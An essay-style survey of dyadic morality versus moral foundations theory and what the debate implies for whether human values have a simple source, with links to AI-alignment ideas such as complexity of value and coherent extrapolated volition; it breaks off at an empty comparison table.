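# Moral monism and moral pluralism in psychology as evidence about whether human values have a simple source

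## The question and the ideas it rests on

In psychology, moral monism and moral pluralism are rival accounts of how people come to judge an act wrong. Monists hold that one kind of consideration or process produces every moral judgment, while pluralists hold that several do and that none of them reduces to another. The dispute bears on whether the great variety of things humans value has a simple source, a wider question that both philosophers and people working on artificial intelligence ask.

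Suppose a man burns his country's flag in his cellar. The flag is his own, nobody sees him, and he never tells anyone. Many people would still call the act wrong, and moral monists and moral pluralists explain that judgment differently.

Harm theorists think the people who condemn the man see a victim. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein have developed this view under the name dyadic morality, according to which every moral judgment rests on the perception that an agent is deliberately damaging something vulnerable. In the cellar, the vulnerable party might be the nation, or the soldiers who fought under the flag. The theory concerns perceived harm, meaning harm as the person judging sees it, so an onlooker who can find nobody hurt does not refute it. *Moralization and Harmification*, a paper from Gray's laboratory, therefore treats violations of loyalty, authority and purity as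 different kinds of perceived harm. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, traces political disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. The targets in their studies include the environment and the divine.

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and others, holds that the mind is prepared before experience to respond to several kinds of moral concern. The original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this view, people can judge an act wrong even if it has no victim. They may condemn burning the flag, for example, simply because it is disloyal. If someone adds that the act insults veterans, a foundations theorist will suspect that they found this reason after making the judgment. An article in The Psychologist by proponents of dyadic morality describes foundations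 theory in roughly these terms and responds that harm is the core of a universal moral template.

Both explanations fit the fact that people condemn the man, so it takes experiments to tell them apart. Those experiments have not settled the argument. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, still treats it as an open question what, if anything, unites judgments of wrongness.

The two sides disagree even about the labels. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) reject distinct built-in foundations but say that they embrace moral pluralism, by which they mean that values vary and that people can see harm in very different places. Defenders of moral foundations theory, writing on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reply that this "harm pluralism" is essentially monist. The defenders are using the word correctly by the definitions above, since a theory that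 explains every case by one kind of consideration is monist, however many forms that consideration takes.

### The same words in philosophy

Philosophers use "monism" and "pluralism" for a different dispute. Psychologists ask what causes a person to condemn the flag burner, whereas philosophers ask what is in fact valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) therefore classes value pluralism as a claim about the normative domain. Many utilitarians are value monists, who think that well-being, or pleasure, or happiness, is the one fundamental value and that friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they contribute to it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, was a value pluralist. He thought that there were several prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them, and that no single feature was common to them all.

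Either view in psychology is compatible with either view in philosophy. A utilitarian may grant that people's moral reactions come from a dozen unrelated instincts and still hold that only well-being matters. The utilitarian Peter Singer comes close to this in a 2005 passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. People balk at pushing a man off a footbridge to save several others, though they will divert a trolley when that also kills one person to save several. Singer attributes the difference to emotional responses that evolved when killing happened at close quarters, and he sees no moral significance in it. A harm theorist could likewise agree with Ross about what is valuable. So a finding that every condemnation involves perceived harm would not be evidence for utilitarianism without further argument.

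In philosophy, a theory that makes well-being the only value would be monist in name only if "well-being" is shorthand for several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. The same doubt applies to "harm" in psychology. If the word has to cover a broken arm, an insulted nation and a defiled soul, harm theorists may have grouped several considerations under one word.

### Complexity of value

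The idea that human values have no simple source comes mostly from thinking about machines. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human. Others tended to propose short lists of moral principles. Yudkowsky described human preferences as a sum of many components, one for each drive in human psychology. Ten commandments might, with luck, give the AI rough copies of the first ten components, but it would then completely disregard the eleventh through the 245th. His example was an AI that keeps people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

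The number 245 is only an illustration. Yudkowsky asserts that there are hundreds of drives without counting them, and he concedes that human minds do not really work by such sums. Harm monism would still interest anyone who shares his worry, because if perceived harm were the only source of moral concern, a goal built around it might leave out much less than he feared.

This argument grew into the thesis of complexity of value, set out at length in *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. According to the thesis, an AI that had to act well with no further information from humans after it was built would need goals containing a large amount of information, and any simple goal offered as sufficient is almost certainly wrong. The thesis excludes only simple goals that state directly what to pursue. It allows "Find out what humans want and do that", which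 is short but refers the AI to humans, who have the missing information.

The intuitive case starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues against shortening the list by treating some items as mere means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness. An agent that can only slightly increase freedom may well do so for the sake of happiness. But an agent that could do anything would find better means, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer need to promote freedom. Anyone who objects to that outcome values something besides happiness.

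Factual knowledge seems to have a short core, a preference for simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit trees and spot enemies, and the same abilities later let them work out the motions of the planets. If human values have no such core, a mind that gets moral problems A, B and C right may still get D badly wrong.

Fragility of value is a separate claim from complexity of value, though the two are often made together. It holds that a slightly wrong description of human values could miss most of what matters. *Complexity of value*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, compares this to dialling nine digits out of ten correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to a friend. Values could be complex without being fragile if an approximate description captured most of what mattered.

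### Description length

Something is simple, in the sense used here, if it has a short description. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it exactly. A thousand-digit string that repeats 01 can be described as "write 01 five hundred times", but a record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. A theory of value is compact in this sense if its full description is short, including every assumption needed to derive particular judgments.

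Arbital gives a general reason to expect that values are not compact. Most strings do not compress, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, and each program prints only one string. According to Arbital, fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true, but the actual share is far smaller, about 1 in 2^80, or one in 10^24, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits.

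The arithmetic is hard to apply to values because it is about strings picked at random, and nobody picked human values that way. The digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone likes. A long, untidy list of values might also have a short source, and counting strings cannot rule that out. Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the thesis for certain without first deciding what would make a claim about value correct.

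A better argument, which appears on LessWrong's page, is about where human values actually came from. Natural selection turned its various pressures into separate psychological drives, which now run whether or not they serve the purpose that produced them, so there is no particular reason to expect them to reduce to one another. Much of the question is then one for psychology, since monists and pluralists disagree about whether morality runs on one such process or several.

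Among monists, Gray and Pratt (2024) come closest to claiming that human values have a compact source, in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*. They argue that people build perceptions of harm from universal elements such as intention, causation and suffering, and that cultural context shapes the result, so that many values arise from a common moral mind. In terms of description length, this would be a short value generator with a long output. But if the description has to include everything each culture teaches about who can suffer and from what, the elements of harm may be the smallest part of it.

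Moral psychology also covers only some human values, because its studies mostly ask people how wrong an act is. Frankena's list includes beauty, adventure and the satisfactions of achievement, which even a perfect account of condemnation would not explain. LessWrong's page allows for this difference. It says one can coherently suppose that only some values are morally relevant and that these form a manageable subset. Harm monism, if true, would be evidence about that subset.

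### Two pictures of reflection

People hold some of their values out of carelessness or ignorance and would drop them if they reconsidered. Both sides of the argument over whether human values are complex therefore appeal to some form of idealized reflection, in which people correct their errors, learn the relevant facts and think at length before deciding what they value.

The older idea is reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain, and looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they agree. Suppose she is sure that the man in the cellar did wrong, and equally sure that an act is wrong only if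 it hurts someone. She can decide that he did nothing wrong, give up the principle, or conclude on examination that he did hurt someone, and the method doesn't determine which she should choose.

In the narrow form, the principles do little more than organize the judgments she already has. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes a speaker's competence in a language. It also requires the principles to be parsimonious. Rawls preferred the wide form, in which even her firmest convictions are provisional and she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, including those of psychology. He allowed that her sense of justice might change radically, and that even one person might not have a single equilibrium. He set those questions aside, calling the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose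 objective moral truths.

The second version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he meant for an AI to compute. He begins with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The full proposal extends the idea to all of humanity. Our coherent extrapolated volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had developed further in one another's company.

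The part about the people we would like to be goes well beyond correcting factual errors. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and a less hateful Fred would look back on the killing with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include it. He also wants the AI to track how uncertain such a prediction is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the present Fred. He wants it to act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree.

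Yudkowsky thought a simple, unifying theory of value quite unlikely, but he designed his extrapolation procedure to find any argument that would convince every open-minded human.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, survey psychology and neuroscience for evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. But they also suggest that the values people would hold in reflective equilibrium might be simpler and easier to specify than their present ones. For example, a person who could choose her own preferences might no longer want regular ice cream. Muehlhauser and Helm offer no evidence that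 reflection does simplify values, but nothing in their survey rules it out. Wei Dai, another writer on AI, has also challenged the claim that human values are complex.

### Three questions

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: how many processes produce moral judgments now, how long a full description of those processes would be, and what people would endorse after ideal reflection. A single process could need a very long description if it draws on many learned details about who can be hurt and how, while five separate concerns might each reduce to a short rule. Reflection could simplify a complicated psychology, or it could leave people attached to many things that a simple psychology happened to produce.

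Whether people would agree about values is a separate question from whether those values are simple, since people might converge on a very complicated view or split into camps that each hold a simple one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what makes the future good.

The psychological evidence is mostly about the number of processes behind moral judgment. Inferring what people would endorse on reflection takes an extra premise about what reflection does. If people who reflect simply apply the same harm template again with better facts, then harm monism predicts that critics of the man in the cellar will stop condemning him once they are convinced that he hurt nobody, including the nation and the dead. If reflection also brings in arguments, loyalties they are proud of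 and ideas about the kind of person they want to be, they might still condemn him after thinking it through, and we could infer little about their final judgment from the number of processes behind their first reaction.

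## What dyadic morality and moral foundations theory claim

Harm theorists and foundations theorists both describe what goes on in the mind of someone who condemns the man in the cellar. Their theories are more complicated than the slogans "it's all harm" and "there are five foundations", and many of their arguments depend on which version of a theory is meant.

### The dyadic template

Dyadic morality is named for the dyad, or pair, of an agent, who acts, and a patient, whom the act affects. Kurt Gray set out the theory at length in 2012 with the psychologists Liane Young and Adam Waytz, and has since revised it with Chelsea Schein. According to the theory, people have a mental template of the dyad, written A→P, and condemn an act to the extent that it fits the template.

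In this theory, harm requires an agent who intends it. An earthquake hurts people, but nobody intends it, so it is a misfortune and not a wrong. Dyadic theorists give the example of a town whose water turns poisonous thirty years after a mine has closed. Whether the arsenic seeped naturally out of the rock or the mining company was to blame, the townspeople suffered, but only in the second case did someone harm them.

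Dyadic morality defines harm broadly because it concerns perceived harm. The agent may be a person, a company, a god or a secret branch of the government. The patient may be a child, a turkey, a forest, an immortal soul or people not yet born. The damage may be a broken bone, misery or spiritual defilement.

In Gray's work on how people perceive minds, people compare minds along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. They credit adults with both, puppies and small children mostly with experience, and God and Google mostly with agency. Condemnation should therefore rise with the agency of whoever acts, the experience of whoever suffers, and the clarity of the causal link between them. A chief executive who slaps a two-year-old should be condemned more than a one-year-old who squashes an ant, because the executive has more agency than the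 one-year-old and the two-year-old has more experience than the ant. The causal link explains why people think it worse to poison an allergic opponent by recommending a salad containing peanuts than to say nothing while he orders it, although he ends up just as ill.

Dyadic theorists also think that people perceive harm quickly and by degrees. Psychologists who study ordinary categories have found that people decide whether an animal is a bird by comparing it with a typical bird, not by checking it against a list of necessary features. This is why a robin seems a better example than an ostrich. On the dyadic account, people recognize wrongs in the same way. Burning your own flag in a cellar is a less typical wrong than murder, so people should be slower to condemn it and more likely to disagree about it.

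Gray and two colleagues tested the template with nonsense verbs. Readers who learn that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, think he did something wrong, though they cannot know what he did. Under time pressure, readers condemned a man named John more if he gished Mary than if the sentence named no victim, more if he did it on purpose than by accident, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. This is good evidence that the dyadic pattern is enough to produce condemnation, since the sentences contained little else to condemn. Monism also requires the pattern to be necessary for condemnation, which these experiments cannot show.

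### Three ingredients

In the revised theory of dyadic morality, a judgment that something is immoral has three ingredients: a norm violation, negative affect (bad feeling) and perceived harm. The theory's proponents compare these to the heat, oxygen and fuel a fire needs, but add that the moral ingredients are less distinct and tend to cause one another.

Dyadic theorists defend their list of ingredients by describing acts that lack some of them. Someone who gives a stranger a million dollars does something unexpected, but nobody feels bad about it or calls it wrong. A man who spits into his own soup in a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but dyadic theorists think this isn't immoral because he has no victim. Turning up late to a job interview is foolish, but turning up late to your daughter's wedding hurts her, and people treat it as a moral failing.

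Dyadic morality includes three ingredients, but it is monist about what makes a judgment moral. Norms and bad feelings also figure in judgments about etiquette and grammar, so only perceived harm sets moral judgments apart. Harmful acts such as assault also tend to break norms and upset people, so perceived harm usually comes with the other two ingredients. The theory is not monist about everything that goes into a judgment. Its proponents allow that disgust or a cultural norm can strengthen condemnation once people see an act as a moral matter. A full account of how harshly someone judges would therefore have to include her norms and feelings as well as her template.

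### Comparison, completion and the loop

In dyadic comparison, the more harmful an act seems to people, the more immoral they judge it. The developmental psychologist Joshua Rottman and his colleagues told seven-year-olds about odd actions, such as people covering their heads with sticks. When the children heard that an action was harmful, they judged it wrong, and they still did three months later.

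In dyadic completion, people see harm in an act because it already seems wrong. If part of the dyad is missing, they fill it in.

- If the patient is missing, they see a victim. People who read about flag burning or the desecration of a grave report that somebody suffers from it.
- If the agent is missing, they look for somebody to blame. After accidents and natural disasters, people have blamed companies, God and even animals.
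- If the causal link is missing, they supply one. People hold a driver who crashes while hurrying home to hide cocaine more responsible for the crash than a driver who was hurrying for an innocent reason.

Children also learn that some acts are "just wrong", with no mention of harm. Harm theorists accept that in these cases the judgment comes first. But they argue that the children then come to associate the act with harm, as Rottman's seven-year-olds did, and that a rule keeps its intuitive force only if people make that association.

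Together the two steps form what Gray and his colleagues call the dyadic loop. An act that seems slightly harmful comes to seem slightly wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. Smoking was once a matter of taste but became a moral matter when people began to worry about children breathing the smoke. Masturbation went through a similar change in the eighteenth century, after the anonymous pamphlet *Onania* described its supposedly frightful consequences. The loop could also drive political groups apart, because a small disagreement about harm would grow as each side's moral judgments shaped its beliefs about the facts.

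The loop makes the theory harder to test. If harm and wrongness cause each other, ratings of the two will be correlated whichever comes first. Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto write on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that they accept dyadic completion. A pluralist can therefore agree that people who condemn the flag burner see veterans as harmed. The two camps disagree about whether perceived harm starts the process, and whether anything else could.

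### Foundations as genres

If dyadic theorists are right, loyalty, authority and purity are names for kinds of value, much as jazz and country are names for kinds of music. We can sort values into these categories without assuming that the mind has a separate mechanism for each one.

Proponents of dyadic morality also argue that the names of the moral foundations explain nothing. If purity means a tendency to moralize sex and religion, then it is circular to say that conservatives oppose sex education because they care more about purity.

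On this view, not all values are moral values, and people can hold a value without thinking it immoral to violate it. Even liberal professors want their graduate students to respect them, but they may not think disrespect is immoral. Nearly everybody agrees that teenage sex violates the value of chastity, but people disagree about whether that makes it immoral. Dyadic theorists take this to be a disagreement about whether it hurts anyone.

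Dyadic morality can treat foundations as mere categories and still make room for many moral values, because any value can become a moral one if people connect its violation with harm. Sometimes people think the act harms somebody directly. The American singer Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s, believed that gay rights would turn children gay, cost them their souls, and ruin the family and eventually the nation. In other cases, people think the act damages something they value, and that this damage causes suffering. One of the anthropologist Richard Shweder's informants in India explained that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity and suffer as a result.

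Gray and his colleagues illustrate the resulting variety with a hypothetical example: five kinds of agent, twenty kinds of damaging act and fifteen kinds of patient would combine into 1,500 kinds of wrong, even before counting differences in norms. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an SPSP blog post from August 2015, Schein and Gray suggest that there are as many varieties of perceived harm as of immorality.

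The widow's case is awkward for dyadic theorists. If a loss of sanctity counts as harm, then calling a purity judgment a harm judgment only relabels it, and a pluralist will say that the informant was talking about purity. The further suffering gives the dyadic reading content beyond this relabeling. Dyadic theorists proposed this indirect route in their main statement of the theory, and acknowledged there that nobody had yet tested it.

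### From justice to five foundations

Moral foundations theory began as a reaction to an earlier monism. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, thought that moral development everywhere consisted of a growing understanding of justice. In his account, children learn to see when a custom is fair by practising taking one another's point of view. He placed loyalty and respect for authority in a middle stage that the best reasoners leave behind. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that an ethic of care develops alongside justice rather than from it, and Kohlberg eventually conceded the point.

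Shweder thought that psychologists in Kohlberg's tradition were studying only the concerns that secular Western societies elaborate most. From his research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, he concluded that people around the world use three sets of concepts to talk about morality: autonomy (harm, rights and justice), community (duty, respect and loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity and sin). The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed that moral judgment comes from four basic kinds of social relationship. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt et al., 2013) recounts that Haidt, who had worked with both men, wanted to combine their theories but could not, because Shweder was classifying what people say about morality and Fiske was analyzing relationships.

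Haidt and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue vary between cultures, started again in 2004. They looked for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and for which biologists already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared morality to taste. The tongue has five kinds of receptor, and every cuisine has to please it, but cuisines still differ enormously. Haidt and Joseph proposed five moral "taste receptors", which Graham and colleagues describe roughly as follows, using "sanctity" for what most of the literature calls purity.

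| Foundation | Problem our ancestors faced | What first set it off | What sets it off now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Looking after helpless children | One's own child in distress | Baby seals, cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way exchange | Cheating, cooperation | Marital infidelity, a vending machine that keeps the money |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations |
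| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Signs of rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste, sick people | Immigration, sexual deviance |

### Intuition, preparation and culture

Graham and colleagues reduce moral foundations theory to four claims: moral judgments begin in intuition, the mind is partly organized before experience, culture then changes that organization, and morality has several foundations. They say disproving any of the four would require abandoning the theory.

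The claim about intuition comes from Haidt's social intuitionist model of 2001. A moral intuition is a sudden feeling that a person or action is good or bad, without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning usually comes afterward, and people use it mainly to justify their judgments to others. Dyadic theorists agree that moral judgment is mostly intuitive, but they disagree with Haidt about when harm enters the judgment, because they think perceiving a victim is part of the first reaction.

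Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience", so experience can still change a great deal. They illustrate the idea with an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. The monkeys watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a toy snake, and became afraid of it after a single viewing. Other monkeys watched an adult that seemed to be afraid of plastic flowers, and did not become afraid of the flowers. So the monkeys had not evolved a fear of snakes, but they had evolved to learn that fear easily, which psychologists call preparedness.

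Graham and colleagues suspect that moral learning is similar. Children need little encouragement to take revenge on someone who treats them unfairly, but they can hear every Sunday for twenty years about a man who loved his enemies and still find his example hard to follow.

Culture shapes how the foundations develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household learns early to bow to elders, guests and gods, and as an adult she bows without thinking when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same readiness to learn about rank but, without that practice, may grow up with little sense of how to show deference. Graham and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot identify the foundations by studying a single society. They imagine aliens who built the same five stone platforms at each of a hundred sites around the world. People at each site later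 built whatever they liked on some or all of the platforms, so an observer would need photographs of many sites to work out what the original platforms were.

This account is mostly about what people learn easily, whereas the dyadic template is about what happens when somebody judges an act. Both could in principle be right. For example, evolution might have made it easy to learn that disloyalty is wrong, and people might learn it by coming to see disloyalty as harmful.

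### What makes something a foundation

Critics objected that the list of five was arbitrary, since Haidt and Joseph had drawn it from their reading of five books and articles. Graham and colleagues responded with criteria, following the psychologist Paul Ekman, who had drawn up a similar set for deciding which emotions are basic. In the wording of *Moral Foundations Theory*, a foundation should be

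1. a common concern in judgments of third parties, meaning that people gossip about violations that do not affect them;
2. a source of automatic feelings, such as an immediate dislike of cheats;
3. culturally widespread, though not necessarily universal;
4. innately prepared, as shown for example by infants or other primates;
5. the subject of an existing evolutionary model.

Fairness does well on all five. Hunter-gatherers and college roommates both gossip about people who take more than their share, and there is evidence that infants and other primates are sensitive to unfairness. The case for purity is weaker. Graham and colleagues' own 2013 summary of the evidence lists none for purity in infants or other primates, and none for authority in infants. Purity therefore has the least evidence of preparedness, and it is also the foundation that harm theorists attack most often.

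The criteria don't require a foundation to work independently of harm. A harm theorist could grant that loyalty is widespread, quick, partly innate and useful to our ancestors, and still maintain that people condemn a traitor because they see the group as his victim. Meeting all five criteria shows that a concern is important and ancient, but determining whether it reduces to another concern takes different evidence.

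The five foundations fall into two groups. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, calls care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they hold groups together. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

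Some psychologists doubt that the binding concerns belong on the same list as care and fairness. Elliot Turiel, who worked in Kohlberg's tradition, distinguished moral rules from social conventions. On a view like his, care and fairness are moral everywhere, while deference to elders is a local custom. The political psychologist John Jost worried that calling loyalty and authority "moral" could make jingoism and blind obedience seem respectable. Graham and colleagues answer that they are describing the moralities people have, and take no position on which ones are good. They admit that some of their earlier writing did not clearly separate describing a morality from endorsing it.

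The labels also fit the grouping only roughly. Rules against impure thoughts or masturbation count as binding even though they concern one person alone, and fairness can concern whole groups.

### Five foundations, then six

The number of foundations was never fixed. In 2007 the theory's proponents offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could show that a foundation should be added to the list of five, that two should be merged, or that one should be dropped. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries earned $500 each for good candidates. Jost proposed liberty and oppression, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed waste and inefficiency, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership, which she had found to matter even among the !Kung of southern Africa.

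Liberty made the most progress toward becoming a new foundation, largely because of research on libertarians. Libertarians scored fairly low on all five foundations in the standard questionnaire, which made them seem to care little about morality. In 2012, Ravi Iyer and his colleagues compared almost 12,000 self-described libertarians with liberals and conservatives, and added questions about liberty. Libertarians scored higher than both other groups on economic liberty and on freedom of lifestyle. In a book published that year, Haidt suggested adding liberty as a sixth foundation.

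The revised questionnaire has a different set of six foundations. Using data from 25 populations, Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality and kept care, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality calls for equal treatment and equal shares, while proportionality calls for rewards and punishments that match what people have contributed or done. Someone can care about both, and a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other. Liberty is not among these six, so the meaning of "the sixth foundation" depends on the year and the author.

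Graham and colleagues expected this sort of change. They say there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or only five (the larger numbers come from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin), and they are sure only that there is more than one. They compare their task to that of astronomers, who had to decide which of the millions of objects orbiting the sun were important enough to count as planets. On this view the exact number is partly a matter of usefulness, so revising the list does little damage to pluralism. For the same reason, nobody asking how simple the source of human values is should treat five or six as a measured quantity.

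### "All morality" and "central"

Gray, Young and Waytz wrote in 2012 that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". Three years later, Schein and Gray published experiments in support of the theory, testing predictions they summarized as harm being central in moral cognition for liberals and conservatives. Haidt, Graham and Ditto think these are very different claims. In their SPSP post, they compare dyadic morality to the Volkswagen diesel engines that behaved differently during emissions tests, arguing that the papers make a bold claim in their introductions and test a mild one in their experiments. In practice, "central" meant that harm was more important, more frequent or easier to bring to mind than other concerns. They also object to the small samples and to Schein and Gray's grouping of moderates with conservatives.

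A pluralist can accept the mild claim, and these three do. Haidt reported in 1993 that educated Westerners have a mostly harm-based morality. In the post, he and his co-authors agree that in the West, and perhaps in traditional cultures too, judgments of harm are more common than judgments based on other foundations. They concede that their writing sometimes made the foundations sound equally important. But they deny that every moral judgment comes from matching an act with one template.

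Showing that harm is the most common moral concern, or the first to come to mind, therefore does not support monism. A monist needs evidence that loyalty or purity contributes nothing to moral judgment once we account for perceived harm, or that people stop condemning an act when they no longer see it as harmful.

Dyadic theorists have since stated the claim more carefully, in a form that lies somewhere between the two versions. They now hold that people typically must perceive some harm before they treat an act as a moral matter. They allow for exceptions but expect them to be rare, unstable and maintained only with deliberate effort. They describe the relation as statistical, not absolute, but still deny outright that the mind has any moral mechanism independent of harm.

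These positions are hard to reconcile. If somebody condemns an act without perceiving harm, even once, something else produced her judgment. A harm theorist can answer that she was repeating a rule she learned by rote, just as people simply know that dogs are mammals. That answer is reasonable, but it means people can make moral judgments in a second way, and the theory then depends on the prediction that rules learned this way fade unless people come to associate them with harm.

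Pluralists' most common objection is that harm theorists have stretched the word "harm". *Moral Foundations Theory* compares monists to Procrustes, who in Greek myth made his guests fit his bed by stretching them or cutting off their legs. If "harm" covers anything that people find morally bad, the theory is true by definition. Dyadic theorists can reply that an act fits their template only if it seems to have an agent, a patient and a causal link, and that experimenters can vary each of these. But almost anything can be a patient. Even for their example at the harmless end of the scale, meditating alone outdoors on a summer's day, they say only that seeing a victim would be extremely difficult. Their reply works only if researchers measure perceived harm separately from wrongness, and preferably first.

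The two sides interpret one case from Shweder's research differently. Among Brahmins in India, a son must not eat meat in the days after his father's death. Atari and colleagues present the rule as a purity practice connected with "death pollution". Dyadic theorists point out that, according to the belief, the eldest son must remove the pollution by eating a vegetarian diet, and eating chicken would make his father's soul suffer. They therefore see the father as a victim and think anyone who shared the belief would condemn the son.

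Haidt, Graham and Ditto object that this kind of reading replaces the question of why people moralize different things with the question of why they see harm in different places. Dyadic theorists reply that beliefs about souls, witchcraft and animal minds explain the differences, which seems right in the Brahmin case.

Graham and colleagues also list findings that they think no harm theory can explain. Incidental disgust, such as from a bad smell, made people judge more harshly in some experiments. Intention matters less to judgments of incest than to judgments of assault. And people think a man who beats a cat has a worse character than one who beats a woman, though they think beating the woman is the worse act. Proponents of dyadic morality reply that disgust is a form of negative affect, which their theory already includes, and that the incest and assault scenarios differ in severity as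 well as in kind. They also reply that people suspect the man who beats the cat of enjoying cruelty and worry about what else he might do. This last reply is plausible, and participants in that study did rate him as more likely to enjoy the suffering of others.

Harm monism can also lead to a conclusion about ethics. The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris suggested in 2010 that the five foundations might all be forms of concern about harm. He argued that people object to desecrating a Qur'an because they believe God wrote it and that sacrilege will bring harm in this world or the next. He concluded that once people give up the belief, they can see that the act is permissible. Graham and colleagues reply that his argument would not explain how moral judgment works even if one agreed with his ethics. Harris also assumes that people who lose the belief will not find another victim, which dyadic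 completion gives some reason to doubt.

### Sealed modules and looser ones

Much of the argument is about modules, a word the philosopher Jerry Fodor used for mental systems that take in only one kind of information and work without interference from the rest of the mind. If the foundations were modules in this sense, a story about impurity should activate the purity module but not the harm module, and each module should have its own emotion. Gray and his colleagues report that judgments of harm and purity overlap heavily and that neither anger nor disgust is specific to one of them. They take these findings to refute moral foundations theory.

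Haidt, Graham and Ditto say they never proposed modules of this kind. They use the term as the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Lawrence Hirschfeld do, for ways of learning more than finished devices. For example, an infant is ready to learn about rank, and a Hindu upbringing turns that readiness into many specific habits of respect. Haidt, Graham and Ditto quote a 2007 passage in which Haidt and Joseph invite readers who dislike modules to think in terms of preparedness instead. Haidt and Joseph insisted only that the mind's structure makes five or more classes of social concern likely to become moral ones.

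Dyadic theorists have replied by quoting Haidt, who in 2012 called modules "little switches in the brains of all animals" and has often compared foundations to taste buds, which are distinct. These comparisons suggest separate devices. The critics are less convincing when they quote Graham and colleagues as placing themselves near the maximalist end of a spectrum of views about modularity. In the original chapter, the spectrum concerns how much of the mind is organized before experience. The chapter's example of a maximalist position is massive modularity, the view that the mind has hundreds or thousands of specialized mechanisms, but a mind could have thousands of mechanisms without any of them being sealed. Graham and colleagues also deny in the chapter that foundations are spots in the brain, and they do not expect to find five distinct patterns of bodily response.

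The more serious dyadic objection is that the loose version of moral foundations theory is unfalsifiable. If the foundations may overlap to any degree, any pattern of ratings fits them. And the claim that culture revises an innate first draft is true of everything in psychology.

This is a fair criticism of attempts to test the theory with adults' ratings. Overlapping ratings do not refute loose modules, and slightly separate ones give them little support. But if preparedness is right, children should learn rules about purity or rank more easily than arbitrary rules, as the monkeys learned to fear snakes and not flowers. Harm theorists expect ease of learning to depend most on a rule's connection with harm. An experiment that taught children new rules of each kind could test these predictions.

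Graham and colleagues can also point to a result that doesn't follow from any definition of purity. People in countries with more infectious disease in their past endorse purity more strongly, even after allowing for national income, as one would expect if purity began as a defence against disease. But they also endorse loyalty and authority more strongly, so the finding is not specific to purity.

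*Representations of moral violations* treats Turiel's theory and moral foundations theory as answers to different questions. Turiel's theory is about the features that people associate with wrongs, and foundations theory is about which acts count as moral wrongs. Applying the same distinction to dyadic morality might reduce its disagreement with foundations theory, with perceived harm as a feature that wrongs have in common and loyalty or purity as kinds of wrong. Gray's comparison with musical genres already comes close to this. It would not end the dispute, though, because foundations theorists think their categories reflect something prepared in the mind, and harm theorists think perceiving harm causes the judgment.

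### What the two theories predict

Both sides agree that harm matters most in many cases and that people who condemn an act tend to see victims, so many results fit either theory. The last column of the table lists such results.

| Kind of study | Dyadic morality predicts | Moral foundations theory predicts | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
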